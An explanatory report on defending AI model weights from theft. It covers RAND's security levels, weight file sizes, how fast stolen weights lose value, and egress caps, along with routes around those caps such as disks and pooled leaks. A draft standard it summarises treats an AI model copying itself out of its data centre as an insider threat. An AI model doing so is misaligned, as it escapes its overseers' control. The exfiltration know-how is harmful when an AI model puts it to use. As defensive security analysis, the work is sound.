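# What Makes AI Model Weights Harder or Easier to Defend Than Other Secrets

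## What model weights are and what defending them means

The weights of an AI model are the numbers that hold what the model has learned. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT or Claude, consists of a fairly short program and an enormous number of weights, arranged in tables called matrices. The program turns text into numbers, multiplies them through one matrix after another, and produces a probability for every word, or part of a word, that might come next. The values in those matrices account for almost all of the difference between a capable model and a useless one. Researchers also call the weights parameters, which Our World in Data's *Parameters in notable artificial intelligence systems* (2025) defines as the learnable variables that training adjusts.

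Training sets these values, starting from random numbers. The model processes a passage and predicts the next word, and the training software measures how far off the prediction was. The software then calculates whether raising or lowering each weight slightly would have reduced the error, and moves every weight a small step in that direction. A developer repeats this over trillions of words on thousands of chips. Later rounds use other signals, such as human ratings of answers, but they adjust the same weights. When training ends, the weights stay fixed and the developer has them in a file.

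Running the finished model, called inference, is arithmetic on the weights. Given the same weights, software and input, a computer in another country will compute the same probabilities as the developer's machines, apart from slight differences in how chips round. Answers still vary from run to run because of this rounding and because the software usually picks each word by weighted chance, but they vary on the developer's machines too. A copy therefore behaves like the original. It needs no contact with the developer and doesn't wear out. Because copying leaves the original in place, the developer may not notice the copying.

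### How large the file is

Two quantities fix the size of the file: how many parameters the model has, and how many bits of storage each one takes.

size in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

A trillion weights at 16 bits each, a common full-size format, take 2 terabytes (TB), or 2,000 gigabytes. At 8 bits they take 1 TB, and at 4 bits half a terabyte. Storing weights in fewer bits is called quantisation. It reduces accuracy somewhat because each weight must be rounded to one of fewer possible values. A 4-bit number has only 16 possible values, compared with 65,536 for a 16-bit number. A trillion weights is a realistic figure, since Mistral, a French developer, published the weights of a model that size in October 2026, according to *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026).

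In July 2026 the Chinese developer Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 on its Kimi blog as a model of 2.8 trillion parameters, the first open model to reach that size. The download is 1.56 TB, according to TechNews' *月之暗面公開 Kimi K3 模型權重，成本效益高衝擊美國閉源陣營* (2026), or about 4.5 bits per parameter. Moonshot's model card, *Kimi K3*, lists a 4-bit format for the weights. The extra half bit probably comes from the scaling factors that such formats store with each block of numbers, and from parts of the model that Moonshot left at higher precision. At 16 bits the same model would take about 5.56 TB, according to 华尔街见闻's *一文读懂Kimi K3 预训练*. The chipmaker NVIDIA has since published its own quantised version, *Kimi-K3-NVFP4*. One model can exist as several files of quite different sizes, and a thief will prefer the smallest one that still works well.

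Kimi K3 uses only about 104 billion of its parameters for any one token (a word or piece of a word), because it routes each token through 16 of its 896 "experts", or sub-networks. This reduces the computation needed but doesn't shrink the file. The next token may go through different experts, so whoever runs the model needs all of them.

Evidence on the size of the strongest closed models is much thinner, since many developers no longer disclose parameter counts. The available figures come from press reports, executives' remarks and outside estimates. The original GPT-4 reportedly had 1.8 trillion parameters, as The Decoder's *Large language models aren't so large anymore, AI analysts estimate* recounts. Epoch AI's *Frontier language models have become much smaller* then estimated about 200 billion for GPT-4o and 400 billion for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In November 2025 xAI's chief executive put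 Grok-3 and Grok-4 at 3 trillion and Grok-5 at 6 trillion, in a statement quoted by the analyst Alan D. Thompson. The highest figures come from Bojie Li of the company Pine AI, who in April 2026 published a way of inferring a model's size from how much factual knowledge it can recall. His method applies a regression to models whose true size outsiders can't check, and the error could be large.

| Model | Parameters | Basis of the figure | Size at 16 bits | Size at 4 bits |
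|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.8 trillion | Press reports | 3.6 TB | 0.9 TB |
| GPT-4o | 200 billion | Epoch AI's estimate | 0.4 TB | 0.1 TB |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 400 billion | Epoch AI's estimate | 0.8 TB | 0.2 TB |
| Grok-3 and Grok-4 | 3 trillion | xAI's chief executive | 6 TB | 1.5 TB |
| Grok-5 | 6 trillion | xAI's chief executive | 12 TB | 3 TB |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5.3 trillion | Li's estimate | 10.6 TB | 2.7 TB |
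| GPT-5.5 | 9.7 trillion | Li's estimate | 19.4 TB | 4.9 TB |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | Developer's own figure | 5.6 TB | 1.4 TB |
| Mistral Large 4 | 1 trillion | Published model | 2 TB | 0.5 TB |

Anthropic said in a February 2026 risk report that its weights take up multiple terabytes, which fits the newer rows of the table. A reasonable guess for a frontier model today, meaning one at or near the highest existing capability, is 1.5 to 20 TB. Much of that range comes from the storage format alone. The table also shows a year or two when the best models shrank roughly tenfold while improving, because developers had found cheaper ways to reach the same quality. Epoch AI did not expect the shrinkage to last, and it hasn't, but it happened for commercial reasons and could happen again.

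### The life of a model file

Training produces the first copies of the weights. A run occupies thousands of chips for weeks or months, and some of them will fail, so the software regularly saves the model's state in a checkpoint. A checkpoint meant for resuming the run also holds the running records that the training method keeps for every parameter. 华尔街见闻 puts the data that a system has to manage while training Kimi K3 at tens of terabytes. A thief has no use for most of this data, but the weights alone from a late checkpoint are close to the finished model.

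Developers then store the finished weights, normally in a data centre. The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, said that some weights were still on researchers' own hardware and laptops, and expected developers to end the practice. Meanwhile, researchers fine-tune the model (train it a little further for some purpose), test it for dangerous abilities and study its inner workings. Each fine-tuned version adds another set of weights to protect.

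Once the model goes on sale, its weights have to be in the memory of the chips that run it, because a chip can't compute with a file on a distant disk. Each running copy, or replica, usually spans several chips, and the inference fleet is the set of machines that run the model for its users. 华尔街见闻 calculates that the 16-bit version of Kimi K3 would fill about seventy 80-gigabyte chips; the 1.56 TB version would need at least twenty. Some customers run the model on their own premises, which puts the weights in a building that the developer doesn't control.

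Model retirement gets the least attention. Taking a model out of service does not delete its weights, and a forgotten checkpoint is as useful to a thief as a guarded one. The weights stay worth stealing as long as the model's abilities are scarce or dangerous. Open releases such as Kimi K3 shorten the time those abilities stay scarce, but a dangerous model is still worth stealing unless the open model is just as dangerous.

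### What counts as theft

Theft of weights means obtaining a usable copy without the developer's permission, however the thief got access. An engineer who is authorised to load the model but takes a copy out of the company without permission has stolen it. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) applies the same test to research methods, treating the unauthorised transfer as the offence whatever access the person held. For an outside attacker, theft also requires exfiltration, which means moving the weights out of where the developer keeps them. An intruder who reaches the weights but can't get them out might still do damage, but hasn't stolen them.

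Misuse, tampering and sabotage are easy to confuse with theft. A user who coaxes dangerous instructions out of a chatbot is misusing the service, but the developer still runs the model and can log the request, refuse it or close the account. Someone who has the weights can run the model without those controls. NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, noted that models people run from their weights are harder to monitor than models they reach through a web page or an API (application programming interface, which lets other software send requests to a model). Tampering changes the model, for instance by planting hidden behaviour in it, so that its owner can no longer trust it. Sabotage destroys the weights or disables the machines that run them. In security terms, theft breaks confidentiality, tampering breaks integrity and sabotage breaks availability. The remedies can conflict,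 since spare copies protect against sabotage but give a thief more places to look.

Distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of a stronger one, is a borderline case. It produces new weights that imitate the original model without containing it, and it can be done entirely through the ordinary service. Some authors still count it as a kind of theft. Open models fall outside the subject because anyone can download their weights, so guarding a particular copy achieves nothing.

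### RAND's yardstick

Most discussion of the problem uses terms from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND. The report draws on interviews with 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies to sort attackers into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5. It also defines five matching security levels, SL1 to SL5. A system at SL3, for example, can probably stop attackers up to OC3. In July 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, also at RAND, reproduced the attacker classes unchanged and built their own levels on top of the old ones.

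| Level | Attackers it should stop | Rough scale of one operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | OC1: amateurs | One person with limited professional skill, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | OC2: professionals looking for easy targets | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an employee with sensitive access and far fewer resources |
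| SL4 | OC4: standard operations by leading cyber powers | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, with state backing |
| SL5 | OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion |

RAND estimates that the top cyber powers can mount more than a hundred OC4 operations a year but only a handful of OC5 operations. The protective measures increase with the attacker's capability. SL1 includes measures such as multi-factor login and access logs, which many companies already have. SL3 requires two independent layers of security, SL4 requires four, and SL5 requires eight, along with a completely isolated network for weights that are not in production use. RAND defines SL5 cautiously, as a system that "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most OC5 operations, and judged in 2024 that nobody could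 yet build one.

The levels are based on a list of 38 attack vectors, or ways of getting at the weights, in nine categories. Many are common in ordinary hacking, such as exploiting unpatched software and stealing passwords. Others involve bribery, extortion, compromised suppliers, intercepting a machine's electronic emissions, or armed attack. The experts scored each vector from 1 to 5 for how feasible it would be for each class of attacker, in most cases against an average technology company with basic protection. Eight vectors were scored as probably infeasible for OC1 to OC3 but feasible for the classes above, so a company that plans only for criminals could overlook them. RAND stresses that strength against one kind of attack doesn't make up for weakness against another, so excellent software security doesn't protect against a bribed administrator.

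RAND describes the scores as a rough centre of expert opinion rather than a calculated average. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed widely about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would hold against every attacker, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Much of the evidence that might settle this is secret, and RAND suspects that its scores understate the danger because most state operations never become public. The levels are more useful as a shared language for saying who a defence is meant to stop than as a prediction that it will stop them.

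The framework assumes that frontier weights are large, running to terabytes and growing, which makes unauthorised copying easier to notice or prevent. It also assumes that the models must be available online almost all the time, which makes defence harder by limiting how far anyone can isolate the machines that hold them. The table of sizes shows that the first assumption can weaken for a while. When GPT-4o replaced GPT-4, the file to steal probably became much smaller. RAND ties the second assumption to commercial use in particular, and a developer that kept a model for internal use could cut it off from the internet.

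RAND started with the weights, rather than an AI company's other secrets, partly because of their value. Producing them takes everything expensive about a model, and reported training costs were $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A rival without the weights would have to assemble the data, research and computing again, but a thief who has them needs only the model's architecture (the plan of how the matrices fit together) and enough computing power for inference. RAND put the cost of inference at under half a cent per thousand tokens, and the thief may be able to work out the architecture from the weights themselves.

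Weights are also the part of a model that a company has the best chance of protecting. An architecture is small enough for an engineer to memorize, and many more people need to know it. Training data often comes from public websites or commercial brokers, so the company never had exclusive control of it. Weights are bulky, and most people who work with a model don't need to read them, so the company can put a restrictive interface between its staff and the file. This would justify protecting the weights first even if they were not the company's most valuable secret, and in some respects they may not be. As Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out, a stolen weight file gives whoever has it a working model at once, whereas a stolen training method can improve every model they build afterwards.

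## How weights differ from keys, designs, source code and know-how

The methods organisations use to guard other valuable information suit weights in some respects but not in others. Four kinds of secret are useful for comparison. A cryptographic signing key is a private number that its owner uses to mark a file or message as genuine. A software company signs its updates with one, and customers' computers check the signature before installing them. An engineering design or formula describes how to make a product, such as a jet engine or a soft drink. Source code is the human-readable text of a program. Algorithmic insights are the methods and know-how that make AI models better or cheaper to train.

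| | Model weights | Signing key | Design or formula | Source code | Algorithmic insights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Probably 1.5 to 20 TB at the frontier | 32 bytes for a common type | One line to many gigabytes of drawings | Megabytes to gigabytes | A sentence to tens of thousands of lines of code |
| Is it a single artifact? | Yes, though copies and variants exist | Yes | Usually a set of documents plus workers' experience | One repository, with copies on many developers' machines | No |
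| How often do people use it? | Constantly while the model is on sale | From a few times a month to many times a second | Whenever the factory makes the product | Daily | Daily |
| Can people use it without reading it? | Yes, for most purposes | Yes | No | Customers can, developers can't | Rarely |
| What is a part worth? | A quarter may be dangerous, 1 percent probably isn't | The question rarely arises, because the whole is so small | Often a good deal | Often a good deal | Often a good deal |
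| Can the owner change it after a theft? | No | Yes | No | Partly, by fixing flaws that the code exposes | No |
| How fast does it lose value? | Within months commercially, but dangerous abilities can last longer | When the owner revokes it or it expires | Often over decades | Over years, as the product changes | Over weeks to years |
| How much skill does a thief need to use it? | Moderate, plus enough chips | Low to moderate | High, plus a factory | Moderate to high | High, plus data and computing power |

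The entries describe typical cases, and designs in particular vary so much that almost any statement about them has exceptions.

The most obvious difference is size. *Preventing model exfiltration with upload…*, a post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, suggests that size might make weights much easier to secure than most files. The Kimi K3 download is 1.56 TB, nearly 50 billion times as large as a 32-byte key, which a thief could read out over the phone as 64 characters. Source code is also much smaller than the weights. A million lines at 40 characters each come to 40 megabytes, and Kimi K3 is 39,000 times that size.

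### One file in a known place

Weights are also easy to locate. A company can list the machines that hold them and concentrate its guards, locks and monitoring there. At SL2, the second of RAND's five security levels, weights stay on servers and never go onto laptops. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that this rule eliminates categories of attack on employees' devices. Being easy to locate also made weights easier to analyse, because RAND could go through the five settings in which a company has to protect them: training, research, internal use, sale to the public, and installation on a customer's premises.

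Source code is rarely confined to a few central locations, because developers have to read and edit it and usually keep a copy on their own machines. Weights can be, but a company can lose this advantage through carelessness. Checkpoints, fine-tuned versions and compressed versions all add files, and RAND's Security Level 2 (SL2) still allows researchers to make untracked copies on internal servers, provided that each copy gets the same protection. SL3 is the first level that requires the company to keep the weights in a small number of centrally managed locations, where employees can't simply make another copy.

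In their July 2026 report, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues conclude that algorithmic insights are harder to protect than weights. The same training method may exist in code, a design document, chat messages and the memory of everyone who worked on it, and a thief needs only one of these. Some insights can leak through a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen. Experts at a workshop held for the study said that even the attention mechanism of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was compact enough to leak through an overheard phone call or small talk at a party. The researchers found no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to defend.

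Under the strictest measures proposed for protecting research insights, researchers would do no remote work, face travel restrictions and possibly live on site. No one could work in more than one of the most sensitive areas, although AI research often depends on combining ideas from several. Strict protection of weights also burdens staff, but much of it can be built into the machines that hold the file, while protecting ideas requires controlling conversations.

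The finding rests on the judgement of 20 experts and a literature review, with no count of actual leaks. It is also partly true by construction, because under the framework a company first secures its weights, which can reveal some of the methods used to make them, and then adds further measures for the insights. The finding doesn't apply equally to every insight, since a custom training system with tens of thousands of lines of code is much harder to steal than a trick for tuning a model. The basic reasoning is still convincing, because a researcher who changes jobs will remember the methods but could not have memorized a terabyte of numbers.

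However, a stolen insight is harder to use, because the thief needs the computing power, data and engineers to act on it, or has to find a buyer who has them.

### Using a secret without reading it

A manufacturer can lock a formula in a safe between batches, but an AI company can't lock away the weights of a model it is selling. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on disguising how weights are laid out in a chip's memory, notes that the same checkpoint serves millions of requests without changing. An intruder who gets into a serving machine will therefore find the weights there at any hour and has time to look for them.

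A secret can be defended even if it is in constant use. A busy website may use its private key for every new connection, but nobody who wants a signature has to see the key. Companies can therefore keep it in a hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant device that signs messages internally and releases only the signatures. Weights are similar, because a chatbot's users need only its answers. By contrast, a machinist has to read a design drawing, and a researcher usually has to understand a method to apply it.

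Weights are harder to protect in tamper-proof hardware than signing keys because a single small chip can sign with a key, while a frontier model fills the memory of dozens of large chips. RAND has recommended developing devices for AI that resemble hardware security modules (HSMs), and *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore et al., 2026) ranks a tamper-proof module for weights eighth in importance among the field's priorities.

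Unlike most other secrets, model weights are probably useless to a thief who gets only a small fraction of them. A rival who gets one component of an engine design, or a tenth of a program, may well learn something useful. RAND thought that a quarter of a model's weights might be enough to provide dangerous capabilities, partly because many models consist of separate expert sub-networks. It doubted that 1 percent would be meaningfully useful, but warned that the field was young and the assessment might change. If RAND is right, a company that interrupts a theft of weights early enough may lose nothing that matters, which isn't possible with a key because the whole key can be sent in one message.

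### Why a theft of weights is permanent

Suppose a thief copies a software company's signing key. The company announces that the key is no longer valid and issues a new one. Computers that check for such announcements then reject anything signed with the old key. The thief still has the old key, but it was useful only because other people's computers accepted it.

Revoking a stolen signing key usually stops most of the future damage, although some devices check for revocation late or never, and the thief may already have sent out a malicious update. Revocation helps less with a stolen decryption key, because the key still decrypts any data the thief has saved. This matters for weights, which companies store in encrypted form. Someone who took the encrypted file in March and its key in June could open the file even if the company changed the key in July.

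Unlike a key, a stolen weights file works without any other system having to accept it. It will work as well as before even if the owner trains a replacement, closes every account and changes every password in the company. The owner also can't add safeguards to the file after the theft, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that stolen models might come without any of the mitigations that can accompany a deliberate release. Destroying the thief's copy helps only if there are no others, and making another takes almost no effort.

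The theft of a design or insight is also permanent, since nobody can be made to forget it. But turning a stolen engine design into a competing engine takes years, and a court can then order the maker to stop selling it. A stolen model is ready to use. A court order might stop a competitor who sells it openly, but would do little against a foreign government that runs it in private. Forensic watermarking, one of the defences in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026), could let owners show where a model came from, but it wouldn't prevent anyone from running the model.

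The owner of stolen weights may never find out about the theft. Someone who uses a stolen signing key has to present a forged signature to another party, who may notice that something is wrong. A government can run a stolen model on its own machines without giving any such signal, and the owner's copy is still in place. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, but a victim could have missed a theft or kept quiet about it. RAND counted at least one and arguably two cases by 2024 in which one of the most capable models of its time had irreversibly leaked. The models were Meta's LLaMA and one from Mistral. Both developers had already shared them with selected outsiders, which is probably why the later report doesn't count the leaks as thefts.

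These differences change where security spending does the most good. A company can reasonably invest in quickly noticing misuse of a signing key and replacing it, but for weights, detection helps most while the data is still being copied out.

### How quickly stolen weights lose value

Stolen weights lose commercial value over time because the thief gets a fixed model while developers keep producing better ones. One measure of this loss is how soon an equally capable model becomes free to download. Epoch AI found that, on its general index of capability, the best open-weight models have been about four months behind the best closed ones on average since January 2026. The average gap in score was about the same as the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The most recent count, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), measures how many days open models took to reach earlier frontier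 scores. On December 3, 2026, it put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind.

For a Chinese developer thinking of stealing an American model, the gap between the two countries may be more relevant. Epoch AI estimates that it has averaged seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. A theft could close that gap for one generation of models, but the developer would still have to build the next one.

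The time that the theft itself takes has to come off these figures.

head start = lag − time to steal the model − time to get it running

If free models lag four months behind, a thief who spends a month on each of two steps has two months left before an equally good model is free. If the theft takes half a year, the free model will arrive first. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) make a similar point in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* about leaks that continue for months or years: the model may no longer be valuable by the time the thief has put it together. Slowing a thief down can therefore protect weights, though it wouldn't protect a formula that will stay useful for decades.

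The cost of making an equivalent model also falls. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that, for language models evaluated from 2012 to 2023, better algorithms halved the computation needed for a given performance about every eight months. As a formula:

cost after t months = original cost × 2^(−t/8)

Google reportedly spent nearly $200 million training Gemini Ultra. If we assume for simplicity that computation was the whole cost, matching its performance two years later would cost about $25 million. Stealing the model would then save a rival far less than on the first day, even if no open model had caught up. This calculation uses an estimate of how fast the cost falls that only runs to 2023, and the rate may have changed since.

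These figures probably understate what the best targets are worth. The lags start at a model's public release, but a thief might steal a model before then and gain the months before release too. Developers can tune their models to the benchmarks that are public, which could make open models look closer to the frontier than they are. The lags would also grow if the companies that publish strong models stopped doing so.

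### Whether an outdated model is still dangerous

A model that can help someone do harm doesn't lose that ability when a better one comes out. According to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, the strongest open-weight model on Epoch AI's cyber index, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese developer Z.ai, scores only where closed models stood six to seven months earlier. Yet a report of October 29, 2026, summarised on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page, found that GLM-5.3 could still turn security fixes for the Firefox web browser into working attacks. The fixes were public but had not yet reached users, so attackers could still exploit the weaknesses they fixed. GLM-5.3 produced attacks for six releases of the browser, at roughly $1,000 each, that needed a single click from the victim.

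How long an ability like this stays dangerous depends more on how quickly potential victims protect themselves than on how advanced the newest models are. A browser maker can shorten the time between publishing a fix and delivering it, but other organisations are much slower. RAND recounts that the SamSam ransomware attacked systems between 2015 and 2018 through flaws identified in 2010 to 2012, and had reportedly earned its creators $5.9 million by 2018. A model that can exploit old flaws will have targets for as long as people run old software. Biological threats might last longer, because there is no equivalent of a software update to protect a population against a new pathogen.

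A good reply to this argument is that anyone can download GLM-5.3, so a criminal who wants its abilities has no reason to steal a closed model that can do the same. The harm may continue, but stolen weights no longer add much to it. On this view, the lag between open and closed models limits the danger from a theft as well as its commercial value.

The reply works for abilities that open models acquire, but they acquire some more slowly than others. The lag Epoch AI reports for cyber abilities is two or three months longer than its general average. The developer of an open model might also deliberately withhold an ability, for instance by leaving certain biology out of the training data. The lag for that ability could then be years, and an average over many benchmarks wouldn't show it.

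A company deciding how long to guard a retired model should therefore compare it with open models on each dangerous ability separately, and rely little on general rankings.

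## How the size of weights slows theft over a network

The time a thief needs to copy weights over a network depends on two numbers.

time = size ÷ rate

An open link of 10 gigabits per second (Gbit/s), which is ordinary for a data centre, carries 1.25 GB every second. A thief could copy a 1 TB model over that link in about 13 minutes, and the 1.56 TB download of Kimi K3 in about 21. The file would probably be gone before anyone had looked into the first alert. At 400 kilobytes (KB) an hour, a rate that RAND uses as an example, the thief would get only 3.5 GB in a year and would need about 285 years to copy 1 TB.

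So size protects weights only if someone also restricts how fast data can leave. An egress limit does this by capping how much data may leave a protected environment in a given time. The table shows how long a theft would take at different rates. RAND advises companies to set their limits as if the weights were a tenth of their actual size or less, since a thief could compress the file or take only part of it. The 100 GB column applies that advice to a 1 TB model.

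| Outgoing rate | 100 GB | 1 TB | 20 TB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 Gbit/s | 80 seconds | 13 minutes | 4.4 hours |
| 100 Mbit/s | 2.2 hours | 22 hours | 19 days |
| 1 MB per second | 28 hours | 12 days | 7.6 months |
| 50 GB per month | 2 months | 20 months | 33 years |
| 50 GB per year | 2 years | 20 years | 400 years |
| 400 KB per hour | 29 years | 285 years | 5,700 years |

### Why a cap is hard to defeat and easy to check

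A cap on uploads works regardless of how the attacker got in. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026), in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, point out that if only 10 GB leaves a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 GB. Redwood Research argued in 2024 that an upload limit might protect the weights even from an attacker who had totally compromised the servers running the model. The limiter sits outside those servers, so the attacker still has to send the weights through it. Most defences don't have this property. One flaw in a login system, for example, can give an intruder everything behind it. Encrypting or disguising the weights doesn't help the attacker either, because it doesn't reduce the amount of data to send.

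Redwood Research also pointed out that upload limits are relatively simple to enforce. A program that counts outgoing bytes and blocks uploads past a set number might need only a few hundred lines of code. The software on an AI company's servers runs to millions of lines, much of it written outside the company, and nobody can check all of it for flaws. A physical limit needs no program, since a cable and its ports can carry data only so fast. An inspector can test the limit by trying to exceed it.

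It's harder to be sure that the capped connection is the only way out. At SL4, RAND recommends that companies strip Wi-Fi parts, cameras and speakers from the machines, and remove USB ports or fill them with epoxy. The remaining connections would go through simple, specialised hardware that can't run arbitrary programs.

Ordinary network equipment is also too fast to enforce the strictest caps. The slowest Ethernet link in common use runs at 10 Mbit/s, which can carry 1 TB out in nine days. An older serial line at 9,600 bits per second would let out only about 30 GB in a year.

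### RAND's two limits

RAND proposes output caps at two security levels. At SL3, a cap is one of three ways to let researchers work with the weights without being able to copy them. The researchers can run any code they like on a secure server, but its total output has to stay below a small share of the weights' size, for example 1 percent a year. RAND describes a server with one connection that only takes in code and data, and another that returns results at up to 400 KB an hour. For a 1 TB model, 1 percent is 10 GB, so the 3.5 GB that this server could release in a year is well within the target. (RAND gives the rate as about 100 bits per second. It is about 111 bytes, or 890 bits, so the report probably confused the two units.)

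RAND also suggests a monthly quota of 1 GB for each approved researcher and a hard limit on the number of accounts, such as 50. These figures miss RAND's own target by a wide margin.

50 accounts × 1 GB × 12 months = 600 GB a year

That is 60 percent of a 1 TB model, and a single account, at 12 GB a year, exceeds 1 percent. To keep 50 accounts within 10 GB a year, the company would have to limit each to about 17 MB a month, which is plenty for text and charts but not for large arrays of a model's internal values. The quotas are also inconsistent with the hourly limit, because a server that releases 400 KB an hour can send only about 290 MB a month, less than one researcher's quota.

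RAND argues that even several researchers using their full quotas nonstop would take so long to steal the weights that the theft would be less feasible or less useful. This is convincing for one dishonest employee, who would need more than eight years to take 100 GB. It's much less convincing for an attacker who controls all 50 accounts, or the server that enforces the quotas, and could take 100 GB in two months. A company should therefore set the total quota first and then divide it among its staff.

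The broader SL4 cap covers every continuous connection between the protected machines and the outside world. The company has to enforce it in hardware, for instance with low-capacity cables. RAND suggests a cap of 5 percent of the weights' size per year but says the threshold needs more research. For a 1 TB model, this is 50 GB a year, or about 13 kilobits per second, which is slower than many dial-up modems of the 1990s.

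Both caps have to apply to the total, because a thief can collect different pieces of the model from different places. Suppose a company runs 1,000 machines and limits each to 400 KB an hour. One machine would need centuries to leak a 1 TB model, but together they can release 400 MB an hour, so an attacker who controlled them all would have the model in 104 days.

RAND's wording for SL4 leaves a similar gap. The cap applies to a "protected setup", which can be anything from one device to a whole data centre, and a company may keep copies of the weights in several setups. If it had 20 setups and each could release 5 percent of the weights a year, a thief who reached all of them could assemble the whole model in a year by taking a different part from each.

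### Fast, intermediate and slow theft

A fast theft is over in minutes or hours, before anyone can step in. An intermediate theft takes days or weeks, which gives staff time to notice it and respond. A slow theft takes so long that the weights have lost most of their value by the time the thief has them.

Capping the transfer rate gives the company's monitoring more time to detect a theft. At 3.3 Mbit/s, for example, 1 TB takes four weeks to leave the network instead of 13 minutes. RAND's SL3 includes automatic checks for jumps in traffic volume, unusually long connections and large amounts of output that isn't readable text. Staff can cut the connection once they find the leak, so the most that can be lost is the capped rate multiplied by the time the leak lasted.

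most a thief can take = cap × time until staff stop the leak

If staff need a week to find and stop a leak, and 100 GB would be enough for the thief, the cap has to be below 165 KB per second. If they needed only half a week, the cap could be twice as high. Better monitoring therefore lets a company allow more legitimate traffic.

Monitoring can also turn an intermediate theft into a slow one. Rinberg's *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* (2026) describes a tradeoff between speed and stealth, since a thief who sends more data is more likely to get caught. A thief who used the whole cap would crowd out legitimate traffic, and people would notice the service failing. If normal traffic takes up 80 percent of the cap, a thief who leaves it alone has only a fifth of the capacity, so a theft that would take four weeks at the full cap takes 20. A thief who can take everything at once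 doesn't face this tradeoff, because getting caught afterwards doesn't bring the weights back.

Twenty weeks is longer than the recent four-month lag of open models, so the stolen model would probably have little commercial value left. A model with dangerous abilities that open models will take longer to acquire needs a stricter cap.

These calculations assume that the company can set a low cap. A public service can't set its cap below the traffic its customers need. At that level, Rinberg roughly estimates, a thief might need only about a day to copy a large provider's weights.

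### Caps in practice

Anthropic introduced egress limits in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4, as one of more than 100 new security controls. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the limits as preliminary and more experimental than the other controls. When unusual bandwidth use suggests a possible theft, the company's security systems can block the traffic. Anthropic also said that introducing the limits had forced it to work out how data was leaving its systems, which helped it detect and respond to attacks.

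Anthropic expected its egress limits to become low enough over time that even an attacker who had significantly compromised its systems would find it very difficult to take the weights undetected. This implies that the limits weren't that low in May 2025. Anthropic added that it might eventually have to keep the weights on networks with no outside connection, and that the limits were a step in that direction.

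Anthropic's *Risk Report* and *Sabotage Risk Report*, both from February 2026, put egress limits first in a list of ten notable controls and explain that the limits make a theft of multi-terabyte weights slower and easier to detect. Anthropic no longer describes the limits as preliminary in either report. Neither report gives a rate, so outsiders can't tell whether a theft would take hours or months.

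The reports do describe measures that make a cap harder to avoid. One prevents anyone from writing weights to cloud storage outside the company's security perimeter. The *Sabotage Risk Report* also mentions automatic tests, run where appropriate when engineers change infrastructure code. These check, for example, that machines barred from exchanging data still can't. The tests matter because a new, uncapped route could make the cap useless. But Anthropic says the whole programme, including the egress limits, isn't designed to stop sophisticated insiders or states that use novel attacks.

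A non-profit task force that includes security engineers from AI companies proposes a stricter design in its draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026). The weights would stay in "weight enclaves", each inside a single facility, on a larger network with no connection to the outside world. Hardware would cap the data leaving each enclave, in case every other measure failed and nobody noticed the theft. The cap would also apply to an AI model trying to copy itself out, which the draft treats as a form of insider threat.

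The draft sets no figure for the cap and leaves companies to calculate one from the size of the model and the attackers they expect. It suggests several ways to work within a low cap. A company could remove a model's intermediate reasoning from its answers before they leave the enclave, or send out summaries instead of full results. The model could also write only the plan for an experiment, which a weaker model outside the enclave could carry out. These methods suit the main case Thiergart and colleagues have in mind, a company that uses its best model mainly for its own research. They acknowledge that the cap works only if the model is much larger than the outputs that have to leave, and that otherwise a company needs other controls.

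### Ways around a cap

The simplest way to avoid a network limit is to carry the weights out on a disk. A pocket-sized drive can hold several terabytes, and a fast one can copy 1 TB in under 20 minutes. RAND's SL4 therefore bans laptops, phones and USB sticks in or near the protected setup. RAND also warned that making sure people aren't carrying digital devices may become harder over time. A company that limits network transfers but doesn't search people at the door is protected mainly against remote attackers.

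Companies also have to move the whole file legitimately, from where they trained the model to the data centres that will run it, and this network traffic looks much like a theft. RAND proposes that several people, including a senior executive such as the head of information security, approve each transfer and a fixed number of copies. Thiergart and colleagues would ban direct network connections between enclaves, so anything too large for the cap would have to travel on encrypted disks. Either way, a fast route out remains, and its security depends on people and encryption keys instead of a simple physical limit.

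Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, ran into a similar problem while testing bandwidth limits meant to let outsiders check that a company was running AI models and not training new ones. On a cluster of two machines with two AI chips each, traffic between the machines stayed below 1 MB per second while a model was answering requests, but loading the model exceeded that limit. At 1 MB per second, Kimi K3 would take 18 days to load.

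Training one model across several sites is a bigger problem, because the sites have to keep exchanging updates that can be as large as the model. Training a model across Sarbakysh and Moskvin's two machines sent 2 to 3 GB between them every second. Synchronising the machines only once every 500 steps reduced the total for a run from over 10 TB to about 100 GB. The model had only 8 billion parameters, which take up 16 GB at 16 bits. Even the reduced traffic was therefore about six times the size of the weights, so a cap strict enough to prevent a theft would also have prevented the training.

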